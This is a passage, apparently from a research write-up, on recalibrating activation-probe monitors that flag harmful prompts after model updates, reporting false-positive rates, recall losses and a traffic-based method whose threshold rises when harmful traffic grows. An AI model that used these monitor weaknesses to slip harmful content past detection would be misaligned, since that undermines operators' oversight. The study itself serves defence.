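The same stored prompts can be used to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 of them with the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. On separate harmless prompts, the average false positive rate was within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons, or roughly 0.98% to 1.02% for a target of 1%.

Setting a new threshold does not restore lost recall. After the Mistral update that caused so many false alarms, the old threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts because it was flagging far more prompts of all kinds. The new threshold caught 35%, slightly less than the 40% caught before the update.

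The repair from the June study, which converts the new activations into the old kind, preserved the probe's ranking in these tests but often left the false positive rate wrong. With one common way of fitting the matrix, the rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for every update tested. An operator who uses this repair should check the threshold afterwards.

Stored prompts used for recalibration are known to be harmless, but they may not resemble what users write, which was the problem with the Dolly thresholds. Recent traffic is closer to what users write, but it contains an unknown amount of harm. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant across an update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the method raised the threshold, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%. To avoid this, an operator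 needs a sample of recent traffic that people have checked and found harmless, and has to renew it as users change.
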